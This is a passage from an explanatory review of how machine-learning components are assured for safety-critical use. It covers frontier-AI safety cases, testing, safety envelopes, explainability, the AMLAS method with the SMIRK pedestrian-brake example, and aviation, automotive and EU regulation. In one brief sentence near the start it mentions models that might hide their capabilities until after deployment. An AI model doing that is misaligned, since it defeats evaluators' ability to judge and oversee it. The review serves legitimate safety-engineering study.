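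An inability argument starts from a specific danger. Habli and colleagues quote a definition from Google DeepMind that describes a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The developer would break that work into tasks, such as planning an experiment or finding out why one failed, and test the model on them. If the model does badly, the developer argues that it would be little help with the whole job. The argument holds only if the tasks are no harder than the real work and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

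The makers of the SMIRK brake needed their pedestrian detector to score well, but an inability argument requires the model to score badly, and careless testing can produce a bad score by accident. The argument also fails once a new model passes the tests. The developer then has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. Habli and colleagues mention early safety cases about models that might hide their capabilities until after deployment.

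Habli and colleagues call this work "significant and essential", but they think it has lost part of the engineering approach. Engineers write a safety case for a specific use in a specific setting, whereas the new safety cases are mostly arguments about a model's capabilities, with no particular setting. They call this "upstream" safety, and the safety of a system in actual use "downstream".

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest drug doses. The developer's safety case may show convincingly that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but that is no evidence that the doses are right, that a tired doctor would notice a wrong one, or that the model has up-to-date information about the patient. The hospital would have to do its own hazard analysis almost from scratch.

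A developer could reply that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and that a biological weapon would be a catastrophe whichever product the model was part of. This is a fair answer for misuse, but Habli and colleagues point out that even a capability claim assumes some setting. A model that helps a non-expert make a weapon, for instance, is acting as a public source of knowledge, and an engineer can analyse that role like any other. They also complain that authors rarely define "capability", leaving readers to infer its meaning from examples.

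They propose joining the two kinds of argument. The developer's case for the general-purpose model would become one part of a larger safety case, which would also cover the system around the model and the trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy. Some of the borrowers seem to agree. In a report that Habli and colleagues quote, Britain's AI Security Institute says that safety cases for the most advanced models should cover "more than just the technical system".

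Safety engineers make a similar complaint about machine learning in general. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that participants in an April 2024 seminar agreed that safety is a property of a whole system, not of a learned component. On that view, a "safety metric" for a neural network is a contradiction in terms, because a detector has an error rate, but how dangerous its errors are depends on the car that uses it.

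Engineers have had some influence in the other direction. McDermid reviewed *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*, a British government paper on the most advanced models, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. But in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt went through more than 300 sources for a new review by the same foundation and found that "safety", a well-established concept in engineering, is still controversial in AI development.

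### Which came first, the papers or the programmes

The rise in assurance papers began in 2016, and the DARPA and York funding programmes and the WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety workshops came too late to explain its first two years. DARPA announced its programme in August 2017, and York's began in January 2018. York was still finalising the contracts for its first five demonstrators that September, so research from those projects can hardly have reached journals before 2019.

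York and DARPA were both reacting to a problem that researchers had already described. York presented its programme as a response to the foundation's 2016 review, and DARPA relied on existing studies of how much test driving it would take to prove a vehicle safe.

NASA and the FAA had paid for much of the early research on adaptive flight controllers, including the study that the FAA published in April 2016. Such contracts had supported individual projects since the 1980s but had not produced a lasting field.

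From about 2019, the new institutions probably added to the growth. The University of York's summary, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, lists 26 demonstrator projects and 169 peer-reviewed papers for 2018 to 2023, or about 28 papers a year. If Silva Neto and colleagues had counted all of York's papers, York alone would account for about a third of the 84 assurance papers of 2021. The real share must be smaller, since some of York's papers would not have matched the search or belonged in that group. New workshops can also raise the count by giving people somewhere to publish work they would have done anyway. The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) announced an apparently permanent successor to the programme, with doctoral training for an initial 12 students.

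Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found growth from 2016, in papers chosen with quite different search terms, and attribute part of it to the spread of deep learning. Such a shared cause would explain why both versions of AI safety grew at the same time, before either had much institutional support.

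## How the research changed focus in the late 2010s

The research changed in subject as well as volume. By 2021, papers on assuring the safety of AI itself outnumbered those on using AI for safety analysis, according to a count by Silva Neto and colleagues.

Researchers also moved from controllers that learn during operation to networks that developers train beforehand. NASA's adaptive flight controllers adjusted their settings during flight. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) expected carmakers to start with networks trained centrally before release for narrow tasks, such as finding objects in camera images. If each car kept learning by itself, the cars would gradually diverge, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the others.

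The figures from Silva Neto and colleagues only partly support this account, with better evidence for the move towards learning beforehand than for the move from control to perception. Of the papers they graded highly, 54.2% were on neural networks or deep learning, but these included networks for control as well as perception. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, rose from under 6% of the highly graded papers in 2019 to over 38% in the first eight months of 2022. The reinforcement learning examples they describe are mostly controllers, many of which learn in a simulator before anyone relies on them.

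Simpler models are rare in this research. Even if every paper on AI or machine learning in general applied to models that people can read, at most 45.1% of the highly graded papers would cover such models. Silva Neto and colleagues see this as a weakness, since researchers are concentrating on the models that are hardest to assure. However, a readable model is useful only if it can do the task required, such as recognising pedestrians.

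The third change was in what counted as evidence. Engineers had mostly asked how well a finished component performed, but they began to ask where its data came from, who chose it, and what would happen after the component entered service. In 1997, Nabney and colleagues already wanted developers to control training data like any other project document, but in the late 2010s this idea became the basis of whole safety arguments.

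Perez Cerrolaza (2023) describes the literature on AI in safety-critical systems as "vast and fragmented". Silva Neto and colleagues sort the literature on assurance into five approaches: black-box testing, safety envelopes, fail-safe AI, explainable AI combined with white-box analysis, and processes that cover the whole lifecycle.

### Testing from the outside

In black-box testing, engineers give a component many inputs and judge only its outputs. They don't need to understand its inner workings, so they can apply the method to a neural network straight away.

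Meltz and Guterman tested an unmanned ground vehicle in simulation and on a real 100-metre course with obstacles. Silva Neto and colleagues write that the tests detected "nearly 1% of unsafe scenarios". They call this rate too high for certification, so they presumably mean that the vehicle hit something in about one scenario in a hundred, not that the tests missed 99% of the dangers. At that rate, the vehicle would have a collision about every 10 kilometres on such a course.

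The tests were useful for finding the problem but would be much less useful for showing that a fix worked. To show with 95% confidence that an improved vehicle collides at most once in 100,000 runs, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a collision, or 30,000 kilometres of obstacle course. Meltz and Guterman considered black-box testing only a starting point.

One response is to run only the most relevant tests. Sun and colleagues used supervised learning to select these for driverless vehicles, which reduced the effort by 99% while covering 90% of the safety-critical tests, with 90% confidence. However, the safety-critical tests left out could include a situation that kills someone, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not realistic enough for real applications.

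A program that chooses the tests can also be wrong. Corso and colleagues reviewed several ways of using AI to find failures in other AI, but Silva Neto and colleagues object that the review leaves out how to make sure the searching program is fit for the job. So the older use of AI as a tool for safety analysis has become part of the new problem of assuring the safety of AI-based systems.

### Safety envelopes

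In a safety envelope, a monitor checks each command or the state of the machine and overrides the learned component when a set limit is reached. The machine stays safe whatever the component does, as long as the limit is right and the monitor works.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary queue. The monitor needs half a second to react and can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

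d = vt + v²/2a

to stop, which is about 39 metres here. The monitor therefore takes over when the queue is 39 metres away, and an engineer can check the whole argument with a pocket calculator.

On a wet road, however, the car may brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor still intervenes only at 39 metres, the car hits the queue at about 47 km/h. Engineers could set the limit at 60 metres for all conditions, but the monitor would then interrupt safe driving on dry roads. This example illustrates the two main criticisms that Silva Neto and colleagues report, which are that envelopes are hard to define and that cautious ones give up much of the performance people wanted from AI.

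Machin and colleagues developed a general method for translating safety requirements into logical rules for a monitor to enforce. They tried it on a robot with an arm on a moving base, designed to work alongside people. They could not produce rules for some requirements because the robot could not observe what those rules would depend on. In physical tests, the robot still violated some of the requirements that the monitor was supposed to enforce.

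The delay between checks is one way a robot can exceed a limit despite a monitor. If a monitor checks a robot's speed every tenth of a second and the robot accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the robot can exceed its limit by 0.2 metres per second before the monitor detects it. Engineers can lower the threshold to allow for this, but that makes the robot slower. Machin and colleagues do not say whether their robot used AI, so their results show how hard it is to write an envelope even before anyone puts a learned component inside it.

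Kuutti and colleagues had better results with a simpler hazard. In a simulator, they put envelopes around two learned driving controllers, a deep network and a smaller, weaker one, to prevent front collisions. The envelopes prevented the unsafe situations for both controllers but intervened more often for the weaker one. A record of these interventions could therefore also help engineers judge the component inside the envelope.

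To make envelopes less restrictive, Lazarus and colleagues let the limits vary with the conditions. None of their simulated drones left its envelope, even in strong wind. But they used reinforcement learning to set the limits, so an assessor would again have to trust a learned component. The same trade-off applies on the wet road, where a monitor that adjusts its braking distance to the surface needs a reliable estimate of grip.

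### Fail-safe designs

Other researchers try to make the learned component safe by design, or to build a system that stays safe when the component fails. One method calculates bounds on a network's outputs, as the faster verification programs do, and accepts the network for a range of inputs if every output within those bounds is safe.

Claviere and colleagues applied this to a version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in a scenario with two aircraft on conflicting routes. They proved that 98.8% of the settings they examined were safe. The other 1.2% may also have been safe, but the bounds were too loose to tell. This is much less serious than a 1.2% failure rate in testing, which would mean that those encounters had actually gone wrong. Engineers can plan for an undecided case by giving it to a different controller or analysing it more closely.

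In the "simplex" architecture, a certified controller takes over from an untrusted one, an arrangement that Rushby credits to Lui Sha. Phan and colleagues added a module that retrains the untrusted, learned controller whenever it produces an unsafe command, so that the certified controller should be needed less over time. In simulations of their design, an insulin pump avoided both dangerously low and persistently high blood sugar, and a ground vehicle followed a moving target without colliding.

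Exact calculations quickly become impractical as networks grow, and approximate ones can rule out so many safe actions that the AI is of little use. Mehmood and colleagues relaxed the demands on the fallback controller by having the switch predict a short way ahead. In their aircraft example, the fallback then needed tables of hundreds of gigabytes, whereas ACAS Xu's designers had turned to neural networks to replace a table of 2 gigabytes.

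### Explanations as evidence

In white-box analysis, engineers examine how a component reaches its outputs, as they would when reviewing ordinary code. They can't understand a neural network by reading its weights, so they need either a model that people can follow or a tool that explains an opaque one, both of which fall under explainable AI.

Nahata and colleagues chose readable models to predict the risk of a driving situation, using 1,118 hours of data from 20 automated vehicles. An engineer can follow a decision tree's questions to any prediction and object to a particular step. A random forest, which combines the results of many such trees, predicted risk better than a single tree, and Nahata and colleagues could still trace how much each measurement had contributed. But a reviewer can read one tree much more easily than a forest.

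A common tool for camera images is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's output. It could reveal that a detector reacts to the stripes of a crossing, a fault that could easily be missed if only accuracy were measured. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed using saliency maps as a manual plausibility check.

However, each map explains only one answer, and a safety argument has to cover all of them. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) found no method that gives people a useful explanation of a complex model as a whole, and no systematic way to draw conclusions about the model from explanations of single answers. Examining thousands of maps is therefore still a way of sampling the model's answers.

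Other teams use a network's inner workings to design better tests. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, searches for inputs on which several similar networks disagree, while trying to activate as many of their units as possible. The team used the results to improve the networks, which became 3% more accurate. Engineers learn more from such a search than from ordinary code coverage, though it still leaves most combinations of units untried.

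In a study of AI that helps decide when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, Jia and colleagues considered how far explanations can support a safety argument. They concluded that explanations matter for safety but cannot ensure it. A recommendation may be wrong even if the doctor understands why the program made it.

Silva Neto and colleagues report the more basic objection that if engineers could properly understand a large network, they could probably have built a simpler model in the first place. This is persuasive for a task with a dozen measurements, such as many medical predictions, but much less so for photographs, where simpler models do not work well enough.

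### An argument from causes

Each of these methods produces some evidence, but none is enough alone. The lifecycle approach combines their evidence into an argument that starts before anyone collects data and continues while the machine is in use.

Many of the proposed lifecycles are little more than lists of steps. Salay and Czarnecki's lifecycle has four steps, and one by Mock and colleagues has 12, from specifying what the customer will see to maintaining the system. Silva Neto and colleagues point out that Mock and colleagues neither recommend techniques for the steps nor try the steps on an example. Several other proposals have the same gap.

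Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann used the example of a network that finds objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid collisions. They began with the claim that the remaining risk from the network's shortcomings is acceptable, and asked what could make that claim false. A shortcoming here differs from a breakdown, because the network may run exactly as its developers intended and still fail to detect a person.

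Before arguing for the claim, engineers have to express it in numbers. They might require the network to locate people from a certain distance, to within a certain error, with limits on missed people and false alarms. Each number depends on the rest of the car. A detection range of 10 metres is enough only if the car is slow enough to stop in that distance, and a miss rate may be acceptable only if another sensor detects some of the people the network misses. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann therefore treat the requirements as a kind of contract, in which the network must perform as specified if stated assumptions about the camera, the car and the road hold.

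They then divide the argument by the possible causes of shortcomings.

| Claim about the network | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The training data reflect the places where the car will drive | Dangerous situations are rare, so few of them appear in the data |
| The network copes when those places change | Clothing changes, and people drive differently around automated cars |
| It behaves consistently in critical situations | A change too small to see makes it miss a person |
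| It works in the car as it did in training | The car filters or stores images differently |
| It copes with changes to the car | The manufacturer fits a new lens or moves the camera |

A badly placed sensor could also impair a braking system that follows a written rule, but a neural network can depend on details that nobody knew mattered. If the camera is mounted slightly higher, for instance, the system may pass the usual tests but perform worse on the road.

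The evidence comes from all the other approaches. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann list coverage of the training data, explanations, estimates of uncertainty, black-box tests and checks while the car is driving. Estimates of uncertainty can also reveal gaps in the data. If the network's outputs are inconsistent for similar vehicles in similar conditions, the training data may include too few such examples. Camera noise also causes uncertainty, but more data will not remove that uncertainty.

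In 2017 the argument had no test results behind it, and Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann thought that producing them would require entirely new verification techniques. Its contribution was to show what each technique would be for. Someone with a saliency map or a robustness score could now identify which claim it supported and which claims still lacked evidence.

### Asking what is wrong with the data

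Ashmore worked at a British defence laboratory, while Calinescu and Paterson were part of the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. They divided the life of a learned component into data management, model learning, verification and deployment, and surveyed methods for producing evidence at each stage.

They ask for data with four properties. Data are relevant if they match the intended use, so photographs of German road signs are not relevant to a car meant for Britain. Data are complete if they cover the conditions the component will meet, including combinations of conditions. They are balanced if no important group is badly outnumbered. They are accurate if the measurements and labels are right, though accuracy can be hard to define when the right label is unclear, as it is for someone walking astride a bicycle.

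Completeness is the most difficult data requirement to meet. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the images a network could in theory receive from those it will receive on the road, those it may receive after a fault, and those an attacker might create. For example, a fly on the camera lens is part of normal use, while a crack in the lens is a fault. Developers can collect plenty of images taken with a fly on the lens, but they will probably have to simulate most of those taken through a cracked one. Ashmore and colleagues list obtaining or measuring complete data as an open problem for normal use, faults and attacks.

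They list 11 open problems for data and 10 for learning. The data problems include whether simulated images are realistic and whether several people label pictures consistently, and almost none concerns how a network learns. Machine learning researchers had given these questions little attention, partly because many researchers used the same ready-made image collections.

### From a list of properties to a method

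Researchers at York turned this work into a procedure called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template to produce part of a safety case.

Developers first work out which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and translate these into measurable requirements for the model. Next they specify, collect and check the data. They then train candidate models and choose one, which other people verify. Finally, the developers install the model and test the complete system. A failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one.

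*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the requirements always cover performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using a single score for performance, because some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 may kill somebody, while reading it as 30 will inconvenience the driver behind.

Checking completeness involves counting many combinations of conditions. One example in the guidance is a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. If developers divide the time of day into seven periods, the weather into seven types and the hidden part of the sign into eight levels, they get 43 × 7 × 7 × 8, or 16,856 combinations. They can then find missing combinations, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Few projects could fill every gap, so the developers have to explain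 why the remaining ones are acceptable.

The people who verify the model test it on images its developers have never seen and look for realistic ways to make it fail. If the developers had these images, they could train the model to pass those specific tests without fixing the underlying weakness.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. Hawkins and colleagues explain that this is the most common kind of machine learning in autonomous systems, and that developers using reinforcement learning may still benefit from parts of the guidance.

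### One branch of the argument for a pedestrian detector

The safety case for SMIRK, the emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector, was probably the first full use of AMLAS by people outside York. One branch of it runs from the danger of missing a pedestrian down to the pictures in the training set.

| Step | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | Hazard analysis workshop |
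| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian | The hazard analysis; AMLAS takes this requirement as given |
| Requirement for the detector | Recognise the pedestrian whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision | Formal inspection; calculated braking distances |
| Measurable requirement | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Tests on images kept from the developers |
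| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian found where the car will drive | Formal inspection; checks of the data sets |
| Data | Eight simulated people, each in 616 situations | Log of how the team generated the images |

In a formal inspection, reviewers first read a document alone and then go through it together. After one of these meetings, Borg and colleagues added two requirements: the detector must recognise people of any size, and it must recognise them whatever their appearance. This supports the method because no test of the earlier requirements would have revealed that these two were missing.

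The 616 situations come from a grid. A simulated person crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which makes 560 situations. In the other 56, the person walks along the road towards the car or away from it, again at one of four speeds, and in one of seven positions across the road. Repeating each situation with eight different simulated people gives 4,928 situations.

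The data requirement in this branch is weaker than it sounds. SMIRK's requirements cover only people who are upright. To find out what types of pedestrian the car would meet, Borg and colleagues looked through their simulator's catalogue of figures, which contained men and women in three styles of clothing, a boy, and a male road worker. The data include every type of pedestrian because the catalogue defined the types. This is reasonable for a simulated road, but for a real one engineers would need observations of traffic or accident records, and would find girls, women who repair roads and people in wheelchairs.

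Borg and colleagues also had too few pedestrian figures for both complete training data and independent tests. They trained the detector on two of the men and one of the women, kept the businesswoman, the boy and the road worker for verification, and used the other two figures for the developers' own tests. AMLAS asks developers to show that each set of data meets the data requirements, and a training set without a child or a road worker hardly includes every type of pedestrian. The team deliberately chose independent tests over complete training data. If it had put all eight figures into every set, the final tests would have shown only that the detector recognised people it had already seen.

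An average can hide a serious failure at the last step. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than SMIRK's results, that the detector misses the businesswoman in 2% of her images, the road worker in 2% and the boy in 16%, and that all three appear equally often. The average is 6.7%, so the detector meets its limit of 7% while missing the boy in almost one image in six. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, likewise argue that overall accuracy cannot establish safety and that engineers have to examine the causes of errors. A separate limit for each type of pedestrian would catch this failure, but only if the developers had thought to include the type.

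The branch for ghost braking has less evidence. The team generated only 100 situations with objects that should not trigger the brake, all of them spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders. Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons that simulated data are especially limited as examples of what is not a pedestrian. A detector that ignores a plain cylinder may still trigger the brake for a real litter bin with a coat over it.

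### What the arguments still cannot show

A developer can follow every step of AMLAS and still not know whether an error rate is low enough, because Hawkins and colleagues expect experts in the field or regulators to set the acceptable risk. Their guidance illustrates a performance requirement with an accuracy of at least 93%, which allows an error rate of up to 7%. Borg and colleagues adopted the 93% figure for SMIRK and then checked that it was workable in their simulator. They were open about its origin, and a demonstrator needs some initial target, but they did not calculate it from how many pedestrians the brake would fail to save.

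To make that calculation, an engineer would have to know how often drivers fail to brake on their own, how the detector's misses cluster across frames, and how fast the car is going when it finally reacts. The safety case links a miss rate to a hazard in words, but quantifying that link is much harder. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, a group from Bosch and York, found no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of such algorithms convincingly.

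The other unknown is whatever nobody thought to include, since a grid of 16,856 combinations covers only the conditions someone listed, and an argument from causes covers only the causes someone named. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton therefore concludes that a perfect argument will never be possible at the design stage. Burton wants manufacturers to keep monitoring a component's performance on the road to find its weaknesses and any wrong assumptions they made about its surroundings. Ideally, they would give the component more responsibility only as the evidence improves.

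Monitoring can also miss failures. A detector that misses a pedestrian doesn't record an error, and in most cases the pedestrian gets out of the way and nothing happens. The car can catch some misses by comparing the camera with radar or lidar, or by checking whether a person visible in one image has vanished from the next. If the detector never detects the person and the other sensors register only an object, the manufacturer may not learn of the mistake until there is an accident.

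## New rules for learned components, and the case against a separate discipline

AMLAS leaves regulators to decide how many errors a learned component may make. Aviation regulators have so far avoided that decision for the most dangerous functions by keeping learned components out of them. Aviation's integrity levels (DALs) run from A, for a failure that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for one with no effect on safety. The joint standard for machine learning that American and European committees are drafting goes no higher than level C.

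### Europe's roadmap and two projects with Daedalean

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. EASA did not expect anyone to certify a machine-learning system before 2025, according to Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*.

By then EASA was already working with Daedalean, a Zürich company developing camera-based assistance for pilots. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used landing guidance as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and dealt with a network that detects other aircraft.

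The main result was a W-shaped version of the V-model, with an extra V for learning. Developers start from the requirements, collect and check data, train a model and test it on data they kept out of training. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour, for instance if they round the weights to save memory. The last step is an independent check of whether they used the data properly throughout.

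Daedalean's engineers were among the authors, so a future applicant helped to shape the guidance that EASA would apply to its product. The arrangement let EASA learn from people building a real system, which it could hardly have done elsewhere, but it also created a potential conflict of interest.

EASA set out the new activities, which it calls "learning assurance", in concept papers in 2021 and March 2024. Those papers covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit statements) and "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be far away or absent.

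Formal rulemaking has been slower. EASA published its first proposal, on general standards for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and fit the general standards into the rules for each part of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

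### What a declared operating domain adds

The older standards call for developers to trace code to requirements. EASA's guidance adds that they should declare the conditions in which a learned component will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and estimate how well the component will perform on new inputs.

Dmitriev and colleagues give an example of such a declaration for a hypothetical network that finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It has to work in normal light and clear visibility, for signs less than 75 metres away and at most 20 degrees to either side. They translate the distance into pixels for the network itself, which must recognise signs 10 to 30 pixels tall.

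Once the limits are written down, developers can check them against each other. A sign's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign that is 10 pixels tall at 75 metres is 30 pixels tall at 25 metres. Any closer, and it is too large for the network's stated range. But the requirement for the whole system covers every distance below 75 metres. Many signs will have left the camera's view by 25 metres, but one close to the aircraft's path may still be visible. Dmitriev and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily, so the gap matters little here. On a real project, the developers would have to extend the network's range or show that no sign gets that close.

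Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers must define what makes data complete, accurate and correctly labelled, then verify their data against that definition. Developers must also be able to reconstruct how they produced each version of the model, from the raw images to the final weights. The weights remain untraceable, but an investigator can find out which images the developers used.

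EASA also wants a quantified bound on errors with new inputs. The simplest kind comes from test images that the developers did not use in training. If they draw n such images independently from the conditions of use, and the network gets a share e of them wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images, the second term is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images. The declared domain matters because the bound does not cover conditions from which nobody drew any images. Cima and colleagues therefore argue that any performance guarantee requires checking that the inputs still resemble the expected ones.

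In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) adds questions about what happens after approval, such as how an operator would notice that conditions had drifted from the training data. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, a problem illustrated by the crash at Tempe.

### The FAA's first case and a joint standard

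The FAA started later and has worked from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing safety processes except where these clearly fall short. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and plans to limit the first approvals to learned AI.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins replaced a demanding calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The network only suggests an altitude to the pilot, so its integrity level is D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, including the network's operating domain, the origin of its training data and its test results, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper". The agreement settles how Collins may show compliance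 but does not by itself approve the product for flight.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 so that applicants would not have to satisfy two regulators in two ways. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and has since been writing a standard designated both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee drew on AMLAS, a white paper from the DEEL project, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, so the draft includes some of the research of the late 2010s.

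The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment requires level A or B. It defers reinforcement learning to a later issue.

The committee had to deal with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting material and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

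The delay worries EASA, which wants the standard for its own rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. The FAA would prefer measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error, how much its output changes after a small change in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. This position is striking because the FAA has long accepted DO-178C, which consists largely of demands on the development process, but it makes sense if one doubts that a good process produces a good network.

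### Cars, industry and rail

Carmakers already have several documents to work with.

| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Preliminary version 2019, full standard 2022 | Hazards from a car that works as designed, but not well enough |
| UL 4600 | First edition April 2020 | A safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024, a preliminary form of standard | Data, training and safety arguments for AI in road vehicles |
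| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024, a report without requirements | A way to sort AI by how far existing safety standards apply |

ISO 21448 fills the gap that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262, whose definition of a hazard covers only malfunctions. Under the newer standard, engineers classify driving situations as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They address known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and they test to find unknown ones. They cannot count the situations they haven't thought of, so judging when to stop searching remains difficult.

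Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which gives long lists of topics that a safety case must address and requires the company to explain any omission. It does not prescribe a particular technique or a number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800 is closer to the lifecycle methods that York and others developed, and connects them to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

For general industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. For the second, they leave gaps that engineers can fill with other known methods, and for the third, nobody knows suitable methods. A pedestrian detector would presumably belong in the second or third class, depending on how convincing an assessor finds the other methods. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow the report with requirements. Rail is further behind, since the planned amendment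 of EN 50716 would give examples of AI only in areas that are not safety-critical.

### The EU AI Act's later dates

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. For "high-risk" systems, the duties include managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping records and providing for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

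Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. Instead, EU lawmakers must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account in the separate laws for each kind of vehicle. Article 108 establishes this duty for aviation, and EASA's proposal of November 2025 is the first result. The Act therefore gives EASA a legal reason to write general rules for AI before it has approved many products, whereas the FAA can wait for applications.

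### One network at three integrity levels

Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tested how far DO-178C could be applied to their sign-reading network. They imagined three uses for the network. In the first, it draws the pilot's attention to signs, which are then read aloud (level D). In the second, it warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot does not react (level C). In the third, it helps steer an aircraft with no pilot (level B or A).

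For level D, they went through 11 objectives for development and verification. They treated the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement being tested, which gives a simple form of traceability. Some tests used bad light, or objects that had writing on them but were not signs. They left out three objectives because ordinary methods would be enough, and concluded that a project could meet all 11.

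This result is limited because DO-178C treats level D software largely as a black box, so it hardly matters that the weights are unexplained. At level C, developers also have to verify low-level requirements and measure structural coverage, where Dmitriev and colleagues found gaps that they could not close with existing methods.

They were considering several substitutes. One was to count how many of the network's units the tests activate. Another was to record the normal range of each unit's activity and raise an alarm when an image pushes a unit outside its range. A third was to run two differently built networks, in the hope that each would then need only level D. None of these had an established link to an integrity level.

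The test data were also limited. The team used 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 from YouTube videos. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images, against a requirement of 95%. But even a perfect score on 50 real images would show only, with 95% confidence, that the network misses fewer than about 6% of signs, which is just above the 5% that the requirement allows. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the idea rather than test exhaustively.

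### What authorities have approved

Daedalean's traffic detector was the product most likely to reach level C first. According to its website, Daedalean once planned to have the detector certified in 2023, and to reach level B in 2024 with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date for the detector. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the company was still working with EASA and the FAA on level C approval.

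In October 2025, AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Two months later, the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews (2025) reported that work for civil aircraft would continue alongside work on navigation and targeting technology for weapons.

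Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's initial policy excludes components at level A or B and any not trained offline on labelled examples. No learned component is known to have been approved at either of these levels, the two highest. In its software engineering handbook, NASA similarly recommends that its own projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a safety case.

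Cars are a partial exception. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that relies partly on learned perception, to drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, a speed at which a serious mistake could kill someone. However, the approval covered the car's driving function as a whole, and the driver had to be ready to take over when asked. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so no federal authority had to approve Waymo's networks before its cars carried passengers.

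### The least possible trust

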